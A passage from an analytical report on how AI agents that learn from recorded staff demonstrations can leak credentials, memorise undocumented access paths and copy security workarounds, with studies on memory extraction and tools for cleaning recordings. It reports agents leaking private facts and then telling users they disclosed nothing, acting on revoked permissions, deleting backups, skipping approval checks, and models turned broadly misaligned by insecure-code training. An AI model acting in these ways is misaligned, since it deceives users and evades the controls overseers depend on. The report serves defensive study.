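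Both would work the next time the job failed, but only the first is safe to share. No published study appears to have measured how often recorded skills contain secrets.

Anthropic warns users not to type passwords or display sensitive information while recording, because the software captures everything on the screen and anything they say. It also advises against putting passwords or API keys in a skill. This advice suits someone recording an expense claim, but an administrator repairing a login can hardly follow it, because she has to type a token to do the task. Her best chance to keep the token out of the skill is to read the proposal before saving it, but she can click "Save" without expanding it.

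### How long the copies last

Anthropic does not keep the video or audio, but it keeps screenshots in the Cowork task where Claude wrote the skill. Deleting the task removes them. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says that a deleted task disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days.

The skill is separate from the task and remains until someone deletes it. If Claude copied the token into the skill, deleting the screenshots does not remove the token from the skill. Deleting the skill leaves the screenshots, one of which may show the typed token.

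Details from a recording might also be copied into memory. Cowork shares its memory with Claude's ordinary chat, and Anthropic notes that what comes up in a task carries over to chat. A user can turn memory off for a single task, but only before sending the first message. If recordings feed this memory as other tasks do, a detail of the payroll repair could reappear in an unrelated conversation.

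Using the skill can create more screenshots. In Cowork's automatic mode, a safety check reviews actions before Claude takes them. When Claude operates a browser or the computer, that check can receive the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check.

### Who can receive a skill

On Anthropic's business plans, Team and Enterprise, a user can share a skill with named colleagues. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* says sharing is on by default for Team plans and for Enterprise customers that haven't chosen a setting, except those with regulated configurations. Recipients can read a shared skill but can't edit it, and it stays off until they enable it. Anthropic encourages them to read a skill from a less trusted source before enabling it. Once enabled, a shared skill also loads in Claude Code when the recipient signs in there with the same account.

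A user can also publish a skill to a library open to the whole organisation. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* says Team plans default to "Open" unless the organisation had already turned off an older form of organisation-wide sharing. Under "Open", nobody reviews a skill before it is published. Enterprise customers that haven't chosen a setting get either an automatic security scan or a review by an account owner.

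The scan checks for malicious content, which does not include a forgotten database token. The scan is also unavailable on Team plans. Users can record skills on Team plans but not on Enterprise plans, so the business customers who can record skills are those with weaker checks on what their staff publish.

Investigating a leak could be difficult too. The audit log records who shared a skill and with whom, and administrators have an inventory of the skills users have created or shared, but neither includes the skills' contents. A security team could learn that the payroll skill had gone to 40 people and still need to obtain a copy to find out whether it contained the token.

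Anthropic's design makes some mistakes easier to correct. When the owner of a shared skill saves a new version, every recipient gets it automatically the next time they use the skill. A published skill may take longer to fix. If the organisation requires review, users stay on the approved version, including any token saved in it, until someone approves the correction or removes the skill from the library.

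None of this applies to copies outside Anthropic's system. Users can download the skills they create, and Anthropic's *What are skills* describes the format as an open standard that works with other companies' agents.

### OpenAI's recorder and its activity diary

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called *Record & Replay*. The user demonstrates a task on a Mac, and Codex drafts a skill that explains when to use the procedure, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. The recording continues until the user stops it, so an administrator could leave it running through an entire outage.

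Asking for inputs is a useful safeguard because a skill that takes the token as an input doesn't need to store it. But OpenAI describes inputs as values that change between uses, such as the file to upload or the dates for a report. A service account's password may stay the same for years, so an agent could mistake it for a fixed part of the procedure. OpenAI advises users to demonstrate with realistic inputs but to avoid secrets.

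OpenAI's Computer History feature, released in August 2026, records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between applications throughout the day, and lets ChatGPT and Codex refer to them later. It is off by default, and business users need an administrator's permission to turn it on (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*).

According to *Computer History* (Vaughan, 2026), the Mac stores raw events for up to 48 hours, OpenAI's servers summarise them, and the software saves the summaries on the Mac as plain text. The summaries are deliberately coarse and describe typing without reproducing it. In Vaughan's example, the summary records which file a programmer edited, for how long, and which test they ran afterwards.

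A note like that about the payroll repair might omit the token but include `jump02` and the approval setting. Vaughan reports that the software suggests creating a skill when it detects a repeated workflow, so the note could also lead to a skill that nobody planned to record.

The notes are not encrypted. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* points out that many other applications and anyone with access to the computer can open them. Kaspersky sells security software, but Vaughan agrees that any program running under the same user account can read the files.

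An earlier version of the feature worked from screenshots instead. OpenAI's *Chronicle* says that the software, while running, deleted screenshots after six hours but kept its notes on them as unencrypted files. Anthropic's recorder has the same weakness. Deleting a recording quickly offers little protection if the agent has already copied the sensitive part into something that is kept longer.

OpenAI's *Memories* states that Codex redacts secrets from the notes it generates from past conversations. This is a better safeguard than a warning to the user, but it doesn't remove workarounds or server names.

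### Credentials in published skills

The best figures on secrets in skills come from a public marketplace, where most authors presumably wrote their skills without recording anything. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on a site called SkillsMP in February 2026. The researchers narrowed the sample in four steps:

1. They searched each skill's description and code for words and patterns associated with credentials. This excluded 8,343 skills.
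2. They analysed the rest for signs of unsafe handling, such as code that sends a password over the network or prints it. This left 3,156.
3. They ran those in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with fake credentials and watched where the credentials went. This left 1,427.
4. Three reviewers classified the remaining skills by hand and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the sample.

Of the 520, the reviewers judged 83 to be malicious and 437 to be careless. The most common fault, debugging output that exposes credentials, matters more for an agent than for an ordinary program. When a script prints a token for debugging, the agent's software captures the output and adds it to the model's input. Anyone who can question the agent in that session may then be able to get the token by asking for it. The token could also end up in any notes the agent keeps.

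A recorded skill is more likely to go wrong simply by including a credential. The researchers found credentials written directly into 107 skills, about 0.6% of the sample. They saw signs of AI-assisted development in 72% of these cases and concluded that coding tools spread this practice. To support that conclusion, they would need to compare the 72% with the share of all skills written with AI help, which could be just as high.

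The rate could be higher for skills that administrators record, because someone sharing a repair with a few colleagues may check less carefully for passwords than someone publishing to strangers. It could also be lower, because an agent drafting a skill may recognise a token and leave it out. The study's search could also miss a password in a sentence that used none of the expected words.

Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with embedded credentials after the researchers reported them. But secrets removed from the original projects remained in more than 50 copies that other people had already made.

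### What an agent writes down during a task

An agent may also make notes while working and carry private information from one website to the next. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reveal such information through what they click. The "secrets" in this experiment were private facts about the user, not passwords, including the user's occupation, their account privileges, and the type of second factor (such as a phone code) that protected the account.

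In each test, the agent first did a task on one website that required it to read a record containing the fact. It then did a different task on a second website, which offered one option for each possible value of the fact and a general option that revealed nothing. For instance, an agent that had just read a job title might have to find resources on a site with separate collections for clinicians, developers and educators, plus a general one. The agent could complete the task with any option, and the user had told it not to reveal personal details to any website.

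The agent leaked the fact when it chose the option that matched it, because the second website could see the choice. Across six models, this happened in 61.1% of the 7,630 sessions in which the agent had read the fact. When a different value was true, agents chose the same option only 1.2% of the time, so the leaks did not come merely from a preference for certain buttons.

The agents also wrote short notes to themselves during a session. When the first task depended on the private fact, they recorded it in 93.3% of sessions. When the task needed only other details from the same record, they still recorded it in 25.5%. Once a fact was in the notes, the agent went on to leak it at a similar rate in both cases, 81.3% and 84.8%. Multiplying these figures gives the approximate share of sessions in which the agent both recorded the fact and leaked it:

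- fact needed for the first task: 0.933 × 0.813 ≈ 76%
- fact not needed: 0.255 × 0.848 ≈ 22%

The experiment can't show that keeping private facts out of the notes would prevent most leaks. The agents' input also contained the full session history, so an agent could act on a fact it had never written down. Working with a fact may also have made an agent more likely both to note it and to use it later.

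In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but it leaked the fact in 56.7% of them. After 34.5% of all leaks, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

The results for account settings are worrying for administrators. Facts about how the user logs in were among the most likely to leak, and Shahriar and colleagues included them because attackers collect such details before phishing. For example, an attacker who knows that an administrator approves logins with a phone app can send a convincing fake request. However, the websites were simple and synthetic, the agent did the tasks itself rather than watching a person, and the notes lasted only one session.

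### Asking an agent for a secret in its memory

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested memory that lasts between sessions, using secrets much closer to a password. They added three invented codes to each of 500 chat histories, in sentences such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". Each code appeared in one message. An attacker who could question the agent but not open its memory then tried to get the codes by asking for them directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as a developer who needed a copy of the memory.

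The researchers compared three ways of storing the conversations. The table shows how often each of two models used its memory to answer ordinary questions correctly and how often the attacker obtained a code.

| What the memory stores | Gemma 3 12B: correct answers | Gemma 3 12B: codes obtained | GPT-4o-mini: correct answers | GPT-4o-mini: codes obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
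| Key personal facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| A one-sentence summary of each session | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

Storing key facts instead of full messages cut extraction by about 60% and lowered useful recall by roughly five percentage points. With full messages, giving the agent more of its memory at a time helped both the user and the attacker. When the number of stored pieces in the input increased from one to six, Gemma's correct answers rose from 46% to 66%, and the share of codes the attacker obtained rose from 47% to about 90%.

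Summarizing would probably filter out an administrator's secrets less reliably than it did the planted codes. Those codes were unrelated to the conversations around them, so a model selecting the important facts would be expected to drop them. A database token is important to a conversation about a failed database login, so a summary is more likely to keep it. *AgentTell* also suggests this, since its agents were far more likely to note a fact that the task required.

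Chen and colleagues also tested deletion on a smaller set of 50 histories. When they deleted the original messages but left the key-facts summaries, the attacker could still recover about a fifth of the codes, no fewer than with no deletion. Rewriting the summaries from cleaned messages, deleting the affected summaries, or masking the code in every copy each reduced recovery to zero. A company that deletes an administrator's recordings should therefore also delete or rebuild everything an agent derived from them.

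### Memory that the user cannot see

A company can do that only if it can find the derived copies, and commercial services may not show them all. *ForgetMeNot* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited the free versions of five commercial agents in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, including health conditions, family events and phone numbers, and mentioned these in conversations. They then compared the memory each service showed users with what the agent revealed when asked about each attribute.

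The first column below shows the percentage of the 83 attributes that the questions uncovered minus the percentage that the display did, in percentage points. The second shows how often the agent answered such questions correctly 48 hours after the researchers deleted both the chats and the memory. Both columns cover accounts where the attributes had come up in ordinary conversation, without a request that the agent remember them.

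| Agent | Stored but not displayed | Revealed after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31.3 points | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 30.1 points | 0% |
| Copilot | 34.9 points | 23.8% |
| Claude | 0 points | 0.6% |
| Replika | 9.6 points | 13.4% |

Gemini and Copilot displayed no stored attributes in this condition. Gemini also revealed a few after deletion when the researchers asked more manipulative questions, so no agent passed every test. The products change often, and these results may not apply to paid or business versions.

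The agents also stored more when a user pasted in text containing a phrase like "remember this". The share of attributes stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot and from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude. Claude stored half of the identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from pasted text but none from ordinary conversation. Administrators' instructions often contain such phrases, so someone who pastes in a repair guide that says "remember to connect through `jump02`" may add the server to an agent's memory without meaning to.

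An agent can then disclose stored information through its actions. In 31.9% of tests in which Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails, the messages disclosed attributes that appeared only in its memory. Identifiers leaked much less often, at 10%, which suggests that some protections target recognisable kinds of data. Passwords may be similarly protected, but the audit did not test them.

### Notes compared with weights

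If an administrator uses a secret only once, the agent's notes are more likely to expose it than its training is. In OpenAI's screen-reading experiment, no model could type a planted code exactly after it appeared once or twice in training. In the memory experiment, when the agent stored full messages, an attacker obtained about 70% of the codes that had been mentioned only once.

Mireshghallah and Li are therefore right that avoiding training does not avoid the problem for observing agents. This is no reason to pay less attention to memorisation, because secrets are much easier to remove from files than from weights. A company can search every skill and memory file it controls for the payroll token each night and delete any line that contains it.

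That advantage shrinks as skills spread. An internal model usually stays on a few servers, but colleagues may download a useful skill, adapt it and load it into another company's agent. If the company finds the token in a shared skill, it should change the token before looking for copies.

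## Do agents learn workarounds and undocumented access paths?

Changing a copied token does not stop an agent from skipping a security check it has learned to skip. How much an agent could learn about skipping checks from recordings depends partly on how often skilled staff skip them, and why.

### Why skilled people bypass procedures

The most detailed evidence comes from hospitals. In many of them, nurses scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, and software warns them if the two don't match. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) watched and interviewed staff at five hospitals, attended meetings and analysed computer logs. They identified 15 types of workaround. Some nurses put copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts or their own belt rings and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Others muted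 the alarms, or confirmed a colleague's high-risk drug without looking at it.

The study lists 31 probable causes, including chewed wristbands, torn labels, dead batteries, carts too big for patients' rooms, short staffing and emergencies. Logs from four of the hospitals show that nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications in one month.

Direct observation gives a much higher figure. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), trained observers accompanied 272 Dutch nurses on medication rounds and saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (62.7%). Differences in hospitals and definitions explain some of the gap between the two studies, but logs also miss workarounds that look like normal use. A nurse who scans a copy of the patient's barcode on a doorjamb presumably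 leaves the same log entry as one who scans the wristband.

The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when each nurse had six or more patients as when each had five or fewer. The odds did not differ significantly between nurses with more than two years' experience and newer ones, so a company that records only its experienced staff may still capture workarounds.

People treat computer security much the same way. Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers for *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, and concluded that workarounds were the norm and "often are taught as correct practice". At one hospital, staff put styrofoam cups over the sensors that logged people out when they walked away. At another, the most junior team member had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. The paper gives no figures for how common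 the workarounds were.

Posey and Shoss (2022), in *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, asked more than 330 remote workers in many industries to report on their own behaviour. Over 10 workdays, 67% broke a security policy at least once, and on average people did so in about 1 of every 20 tasks. In 85% of the deliberate breaches, they did it to get work done or help someone else do so, and in 3% they wanted to cause harm. People may under-report malice, but the gap is too large for under-reporting to explain all of it.

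The evidence about administrators is thinner. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examines what administrators do when software refuses access to someone who should have it. They often try one change after another until the error goes away, and end up granting too much access. The paper attributes much of this to error messages that don't explain what is wrong. According to *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025), the 2017 study drew on 486 posts, mostly from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. People post there when they are stuck, so the sample can't show how often administrators grant too much access in ordinary work.

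### An action without its condition

The main argument for expecting agents to copy workarounds is that recordings leave out context that can make a workaround acceptable, such as an administrator's role or a manager's agreement. A model trained to predict the administrator's actions from the recording therefore learns to repeat the workaround when the screen looks similar, whether or not it would be acceptable.

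Suppose a company requires a second person's approval for any change to a live server. During an outage, the engineer on call may skip this step if the incident manager agrees by phone. The approval screen appears 100 times in the recordings, and the engineer waits for approval 90 times and skips it 10 times after a phone call. If the screen looks the same each time, a model trained on the recordings minimises its loss by giving "skip" a probability of 10%. An agent that samples its actions from these probabilities will skip approval about one time in ten, whether or not the manager has agreed.

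The developer can make this worse when selecting data. If they keep only demonstrations in which the change went live quickly, they might keep five of the 90 in which the operator waited for approval and all 10 in which the operator skipped it. The probability of skipping then rises to 10/15, or 67%, and an agent that always takes the most likely action will skip approval every time.

In practice, the screens would differ, and the model would learn to rely on differences that predict what the engineer does. It may rely on ones that don't cause the engineer's actions, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from video showing both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts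 the driver's behaviour very well. On the road it drives badly, because the light comes on only after braking starts. A model that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and drives well.

Similarly, if all the recorded outages happened at night, the model might learn to skip approval at night. This case is harder than the driving one because the phone call is missing from the recording, whereas the pedestrian was visible in the driving video. More recordings of the same kind won't add the call.

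Ordinary testing can also fail to detect causal confusion. de Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulator experiment that compared two models, only one of which was given the car's recent path. That model was better at predicting a human driver's actions in recordings it had not seen. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance the other model did and had almost twice as many collisions. A company that tests agents only on more recordings could therefore choose the worse one.

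De Haan and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to ask the expert about selected situations. The developer could show the engineer the same approval screen at noon, with no outage, and ask what she would do. The second is to let the model act and score the results. This could backfire here if the score measures only whether the change went live, because skipping approval would then look like the better policy.

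Researchers still disagree about how to describe the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that some blame early mistakes that lead a model into unfamiliar situations, but calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" however it is described. Most of this evidence comes from cars, games and robots. Language models start with far more knowledge than these systems about why people do things, so experiments on language models are a better guide to what an office agent would learn.

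### Privacy Collapse

In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless-looking training could make a model worse at judging what it should disclose. They generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful responses. In one response, the assistant asked before looking in the user's emails, files or logs, and in the other it decided for itself what to look at. Neither response violated privacy, because a personal assistant could reasonably have had permission to look.

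The researchers fine-tuned six models on each version and tested them on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which a model must choose whether to share sensitive information. After training on the version that did not ask, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% in relative terms (a fall from 90% to 45% would count as 50%). GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 98.1%. On a second test, which measured whether models carried private details from one conversation into another, the average fall was 15%. The models trained to ask first lost less than 1.5%.

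This is similar to the argument about missing conditions. The training data showed an assistant using information its role entitled it to use, and the models then shared information in settings where no such role applied.

The effect also appeared with existing datasets, though it was smaller. The table shows the relative fall in accuracy on PrivacyLens.

| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
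|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| Emotional conversations with irrelevant demographic details added | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| Customer support | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints internal variables for debugging | 20.2% | 18.8% |

Training on school maths problems caused almost no fall (1.7%), so fine-tuning alone does not explain these results. The debugging result is the most relevant to administrators, who spend much of their time displaying the internal state of systems. But the reported results don't include training on the same code without the debugging statements, so something else about training on code may have contributed.

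Standard safety tests would probably have missed the change. For the models trained on emotional conversations and customer support, scores on a test of explicitly harmful requests moved by no more than 2%.

Developers may be able to reduce the harm by filtering the training data. Removing the 10% of emotional conversations that pushed a model most strongly away from privacy-preserving answers reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Reading a saved skill may also be less likely than training to weaken a model's general judgement, since Goel and colleagues found no significant effect when they put up to 256 examples of the over-eager assistant in a model's input instead of training on them. However, the agent can still follow a bad instruction in the skill.

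### Insecure code and the reason for it

Other experiments tested what happens when the demonstrated behaviour is bad. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then gave disturbing answers, such as praise for Nazis or dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

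*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls. One used the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second is more informative here because the model learned to produce the same code as in the insecure-code experiment, and only the stated reason differed.

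The later paper found that a stated reason gives less protection than this suggests. When the test questions also mentioned preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 models trained on the legitimate requests gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate for GPT-4o models trained on the legitimate requests was only 0.3%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which models trained on the legitimate requests were significantly more misaligned than untrained ones, but less so than models trained on the unexplained insecure code.

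Mixing bad examples with ordinary ones can hide the misalignment they cause. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Workarounds would also be a minority of an administrator's recordings, so a company should test the agent in situations that resemble the ones where its staff used workarounds.

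Emergent misalignment is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in all four model families it tested, including GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Model size may explain much of the difference between these results.

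Stopping training early avoided the problem in most of Schreiber and Goldstein's cases, while the models kept an average of 93% of what they had learned about the task, which was writing insecure code. Early stopping would therefore not help much if a company is worried that its agent will copy a shortcut, because the agent could behave well in conversation and still have learned most of the shortcut.

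These experiments are therefore weak evidence that learning a few workarounds would make an agent broadly malicious. They more strongly support the claims that models readily learn the insecure behaviour they are shown and that giving a legitimate reason for that behaviour changes what else they learn.

### The nearest tests with agents

The idea that agents pick up bad habits from staff is popular in the security industry. *What happens when your AI assistant learns your bad workplace habits?* (Davison, 2026) quotes Anna Collard of KnowBe4, which sells security training, who compares agents to "digital toddlers" that copy what they see. The article includes no data, and no published experiment appears to have recorded people taking insecure shortcuts, trained an agent on the recordings, and counted how often it took the same shortcuts.

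Several studies come close to testing this. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training agents on harmless web and coding tasks made them better at the work but also more likely to behave harmfully. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of an agent using tools, then tested it in a scenario where it could leak information. The model leaked information in 4.6% of runs before training and about 24% afterwards. Filtering the harmful actions out of the training data made no meaningful difference. Records that were harmless from the start still raised the rate to 15.5%, so more than half of the increase did not depend on harmful examples.

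Saved skills have a related problem. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents harmful requests along with a record of an earlier, harmless task. Agents took more unsafe actions when the record had been rewritten as a skill than when they saw the original, probably because they treat a skill as an instruction and the original record as a description of a single past event.

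*Safactory* (2026), however, reports that lessons distilled from an agent's past interactions made the model Kimi K2.5 significantly safer when operating a computer. So a skill drawn from experience can make an agent more or less careful, depending on what the person or model writing it includes.

### Reasons to expect less copying

Current models are trained on many security policies and accounts of breaches as well as the recordings, so they may recognise that switching off an approval check is unusual. This background helps with general rules, but a model can't use it to determine whether a particular company's incident manager agreed to an exception last night.

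*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested how cautious agents are when their memory contains permissions that have since been revoked. Agents on the two vulnerable memory systems acted on the old permission in 583 of 720 runs (81.0%) in scenarios where the prompt contained no rule about the action, and in 116 of 900 (12.9%) where it contained a rule against it. The scenarios differed in other ways, so the rule may not account for the whole gap. Even with a rule, agents deleted backups in 83 of 180 runs, though they waived a second login factor in only one of 180. Writing the company's policy into the prompt takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but it is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

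A demonstration can also include the reason for an action. The engineer can say aloud that the incident manager has approved the exception, or the developer can add this to the task instruction. The experiments with insecure code suggest that stating the reason would help. So does *When Not to Imitate* (2026), which measured how strongly a model preferred a tool that looked suitable but was wrong for the task. The score was 7.31 without any skills, rose to 10.71 with two skills based only on past successes, and fell to 2.26 with skills that also described when not to use the procedure.

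However, the reason has to be the real one. If another model writes the reasoning, as in OpenCUA, its input may show an engineer skipping approval but not the phone call. The model could then write "The approval step is blocking the change, so I will skip it." The agent would learn a plausible reason that applies whenever approval is slow.

The hardest objection is that employers want agents to learn some workarounds. Koppel, Smith and colleagues describe a medical records system that would not let clinicians end a session until they had ordered a blood thinner, even for a patient already taking one. Clinicians ordered a second dose, quit, logged back in and cancelled it. An agent that refused to do this could not use the system. But if an agent learned from a recording that ended when the clinician quit, it would leave the second order in place, and the extra dose could kill the patient.

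A company therefore has to decide which workarounds to allow, rather than delete them all, and write down when each one applies and what must be done afterward. Often it can remove the need for a workaround instead. When the barcode study by Koppel and colleagues traced workarounds to failing batteries, one hospital group replaced the batteries in every machine.

### Access paths

An agent can learn an access path without understanding why it exists. Learning the path may also be part of the task, unlike memorising a password, which is an accident of training. If the agent can only repair a job through an unlisted server, such as `jump02` in the payroll example, successful training will teach it to connect through that server.

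An agent that has learned an undocumented route can reveal it or use it. If an employee asks how to reach the payroll database, the agent might give them the server's name, which doesn't look confidential. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests how misleading memories affect agents, found that agents passed on room numbers, phone numbers and salaries as if these were ordinary context, though all of them look more sensitive than a server name.

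If the agent connects through the old server, the database will still check the agent's permissions. But this route may bypass a firewall or monitoring system that the company relies on, and the agent may try it whenever the official connection fails. The agent might also use the route for a colleague who could not have used it alone.

Closing or banning a route does not remove it from an agent's memory. In one scenario from *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, agents followed a stored but no longer valid instruction about access in 115 of 180 runs. A filter that kept revoked entries out of the agent's input reduced this to zero. No equivalent filter exists for a route stored in a model's weights, so the company has to block the route on the network.

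Workarounds can also create new access paths. For example, an administrator might fix an access error by giving a whole department permission to open a folder, without recording why. An agent that learns this fix may repeat it every time it meets a similar error, far more often than one administrator would.

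## How can recordings be cleaned before they are used?

Removing a password from a recording is far easier than removing it from a trained model, where neither differential privacy nor unlearning proved reliable. A company can record less, search its recordings for sensitive data, mask or replace what it finds, ask people to check the result, and then delete the originals.

### Recording less

The simplest setting on a recorder is a list of applications to record. An agent learning the payroll repair needs to see the job scheduler and the terminal, but not the administrator's password manager. Listing the applications to record is safer than listing those to exclude, because the recorder then ignores any program that nobody thought about.

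Neither kind of list helps with the database token, because the administrator types it into the same terminal she uses for the repair. She could pause the recording, but a pause button, like the one Meta gave its employees, works only if people remember to press it. The recorder can do some of this automatically by stopping when the password manager comes to the front and by logging that she pasted something without saving the clipboard's contents.

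A recorder can also ignore typing in password fields. Applications normally mark these fields so that the computer displays dots, and the recorder can read the same mark. It should replace the keystrokes with a note that the user entered a password. Otherwise the agent sees a login form followed by a logged-in page, with nothing in between. Terminals are harder because they have no fields. A recorder can watch for a password prompt, as sudo does, but this can fail if the prompt prints a star for each character.

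These settings would keep the service-account password out of the payroll recording, but not the token, the server name `jump02` or the click that switched off the approval check.

### Finding secrets in text

Software then has to find and remove secrets in whatever the recorder saved. Its recall is the share of secrets it finds, and its precision is the share of the items it flags that are secrets. Secrets stay in the data if recall is low, and the software removes harmless text that the agent could have learned from if precision is low.

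Simple scanners look for known formats, such as GitHub tokens, and miss passwords with no fixed form. Newer detectors are language models that also use the surrounding words. Anyone can download one of these, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, and run it on a laptop, so the recordings never have to leave the company. It sorts each piece of text into one of eight categories, including names, private web addresses and secrets, or into none. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on credentials that programmers had left in source code. Recall was 96.5% and precision was 75.0%, so about a quarter of what it flagged was harmless.

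They also tested it on short invented examples, some of which included a clue to what the item was, such as "This is my home landline number". The table shows recall for each type of content.

| Type of content | No clue | Clue before the item | Clue after the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password, key or other secret | 36.1% | 70.8% | 41.6% |
| Private web or IP address | 83.5% | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Account number | 79.7% | 100% | 91.6% |
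| Person's name | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Email address | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Postal address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Private date | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |

Secret detection performed much worse here than in source code, probably because code usually includes a clue, such as the word `password` before an equals sign. A keystroke log often contains only the string itself. A company may therefore be able to improve recall with little effort by giving the detector the field name or prompt text along with what the person typed.

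Terminals also break long strings across lines, and text-recognition software can insert stray spaces. In tests with all kinds of private information, the filter's recall was 81.2% for items split by line breaks and 63.1% for items split by odd spacing. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter can miss unfamiliar credential formats and mistake harmless random-looking strings, such as file hashes, for secrets.

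*ScreenLeak* tested several tools on text closer to what a recorder collects. Beaumont, whose company sells screen-recording software, used only 422 short strings, such as window titles and fragments of text recognised from screens. The table shows how often each tool caught everything sensitive in a string.

| Tool | Nothing missed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.8% |
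| Privacy Filter, fine-tuned on screen text | 80.9% |
| Privacy Filter, as released | 38.6% |
| Google Cloud DLP | 37.7% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 35.4% |
| Simple pattern matching | 33.9% |

The released Privacy Filter scored low partly because Beaumont also counted company names, which the filter has no category for. The large commercial models did best, but using them normally means sending uncleaned recordings to another company.

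Fine-tuning a small detector on a company's own recordings looks like the better choice. De Bourcy and colleagues found that training on a tenth of a set of legal and medical texts raised the filter's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, from 54.5% to 96.2%. An independent evaluation, Uppala's *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), also supports fine-tuning. It tested the released version on 32 datasets, and recall on English personal data ranged from 49% for financial documents to 85% for general text. A different small model outperformed it after training on about 500 labelled examples, or 1,000 for medical text. However, the comparison favoured that model, because Uppala counted any overlap with the right answer as correct for it but required exact boundaries from Privacy Filter. Uppala reports no results for secrets.

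### Finding secrets in screenshots

Images are harder to clean. In *GUIGuard-Bench*, eight AI models found an average of only 13.5% of the private items on PC screens. They were better at the simpler task of judging whether a screenshot contained anything private, with 63.3% accuracy on PC and 89.0% on Android. This is still too unreliable for deciding which frames a company can skip when cleaning.

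Wang and colleagues also broke down recall by type of content for one model, Qwen3.5, across both platforms:

- names, usernames and other identity details: 11.1%;
- contact and financial details: 7.3%;
- technical identifiers, such as IP addresses: 7.2%;
- behaviour, such as browsing history and location: 5.2%;
- sensitive personal data, such as health or religion: 5.1%;
- preferences and other inferences about the person: 2.4%.

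None of the six categories is specifically for passwords or keys, so the benchmark gives no separate figure for them.

The results in *ScreenLeak* look even worse. Beaumont generated 221 imitation screenshots of applications such as Slack, GitHub and a terminal, 190 of which contained sensitive information. The three large commercial models found all the sensitive information in fewer than 5% of those 190. A much smaller detector, trained for the purpose, did so in 95.3%. But Beaumont trained it on images from the same generator, with the same page templates and the same pools of names and secrets, and acknowledges that it would probably do less well on real screens.

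Both benchmarks probably exaggerate how much a cautious company would miss, because they require a detector to draw a tight box. Suppose a detector draws a box that covers the whole password but has twice the necessary area. Its overlap score, which is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is 0.5. *GUIGuard-Bench* requires at least 0.6, so it would count the password as missed, even though blacking out the detector's box would hide it completely. *ScreenLeak* requires only 0.3, so it would accept this box but not a mask over the whole line.

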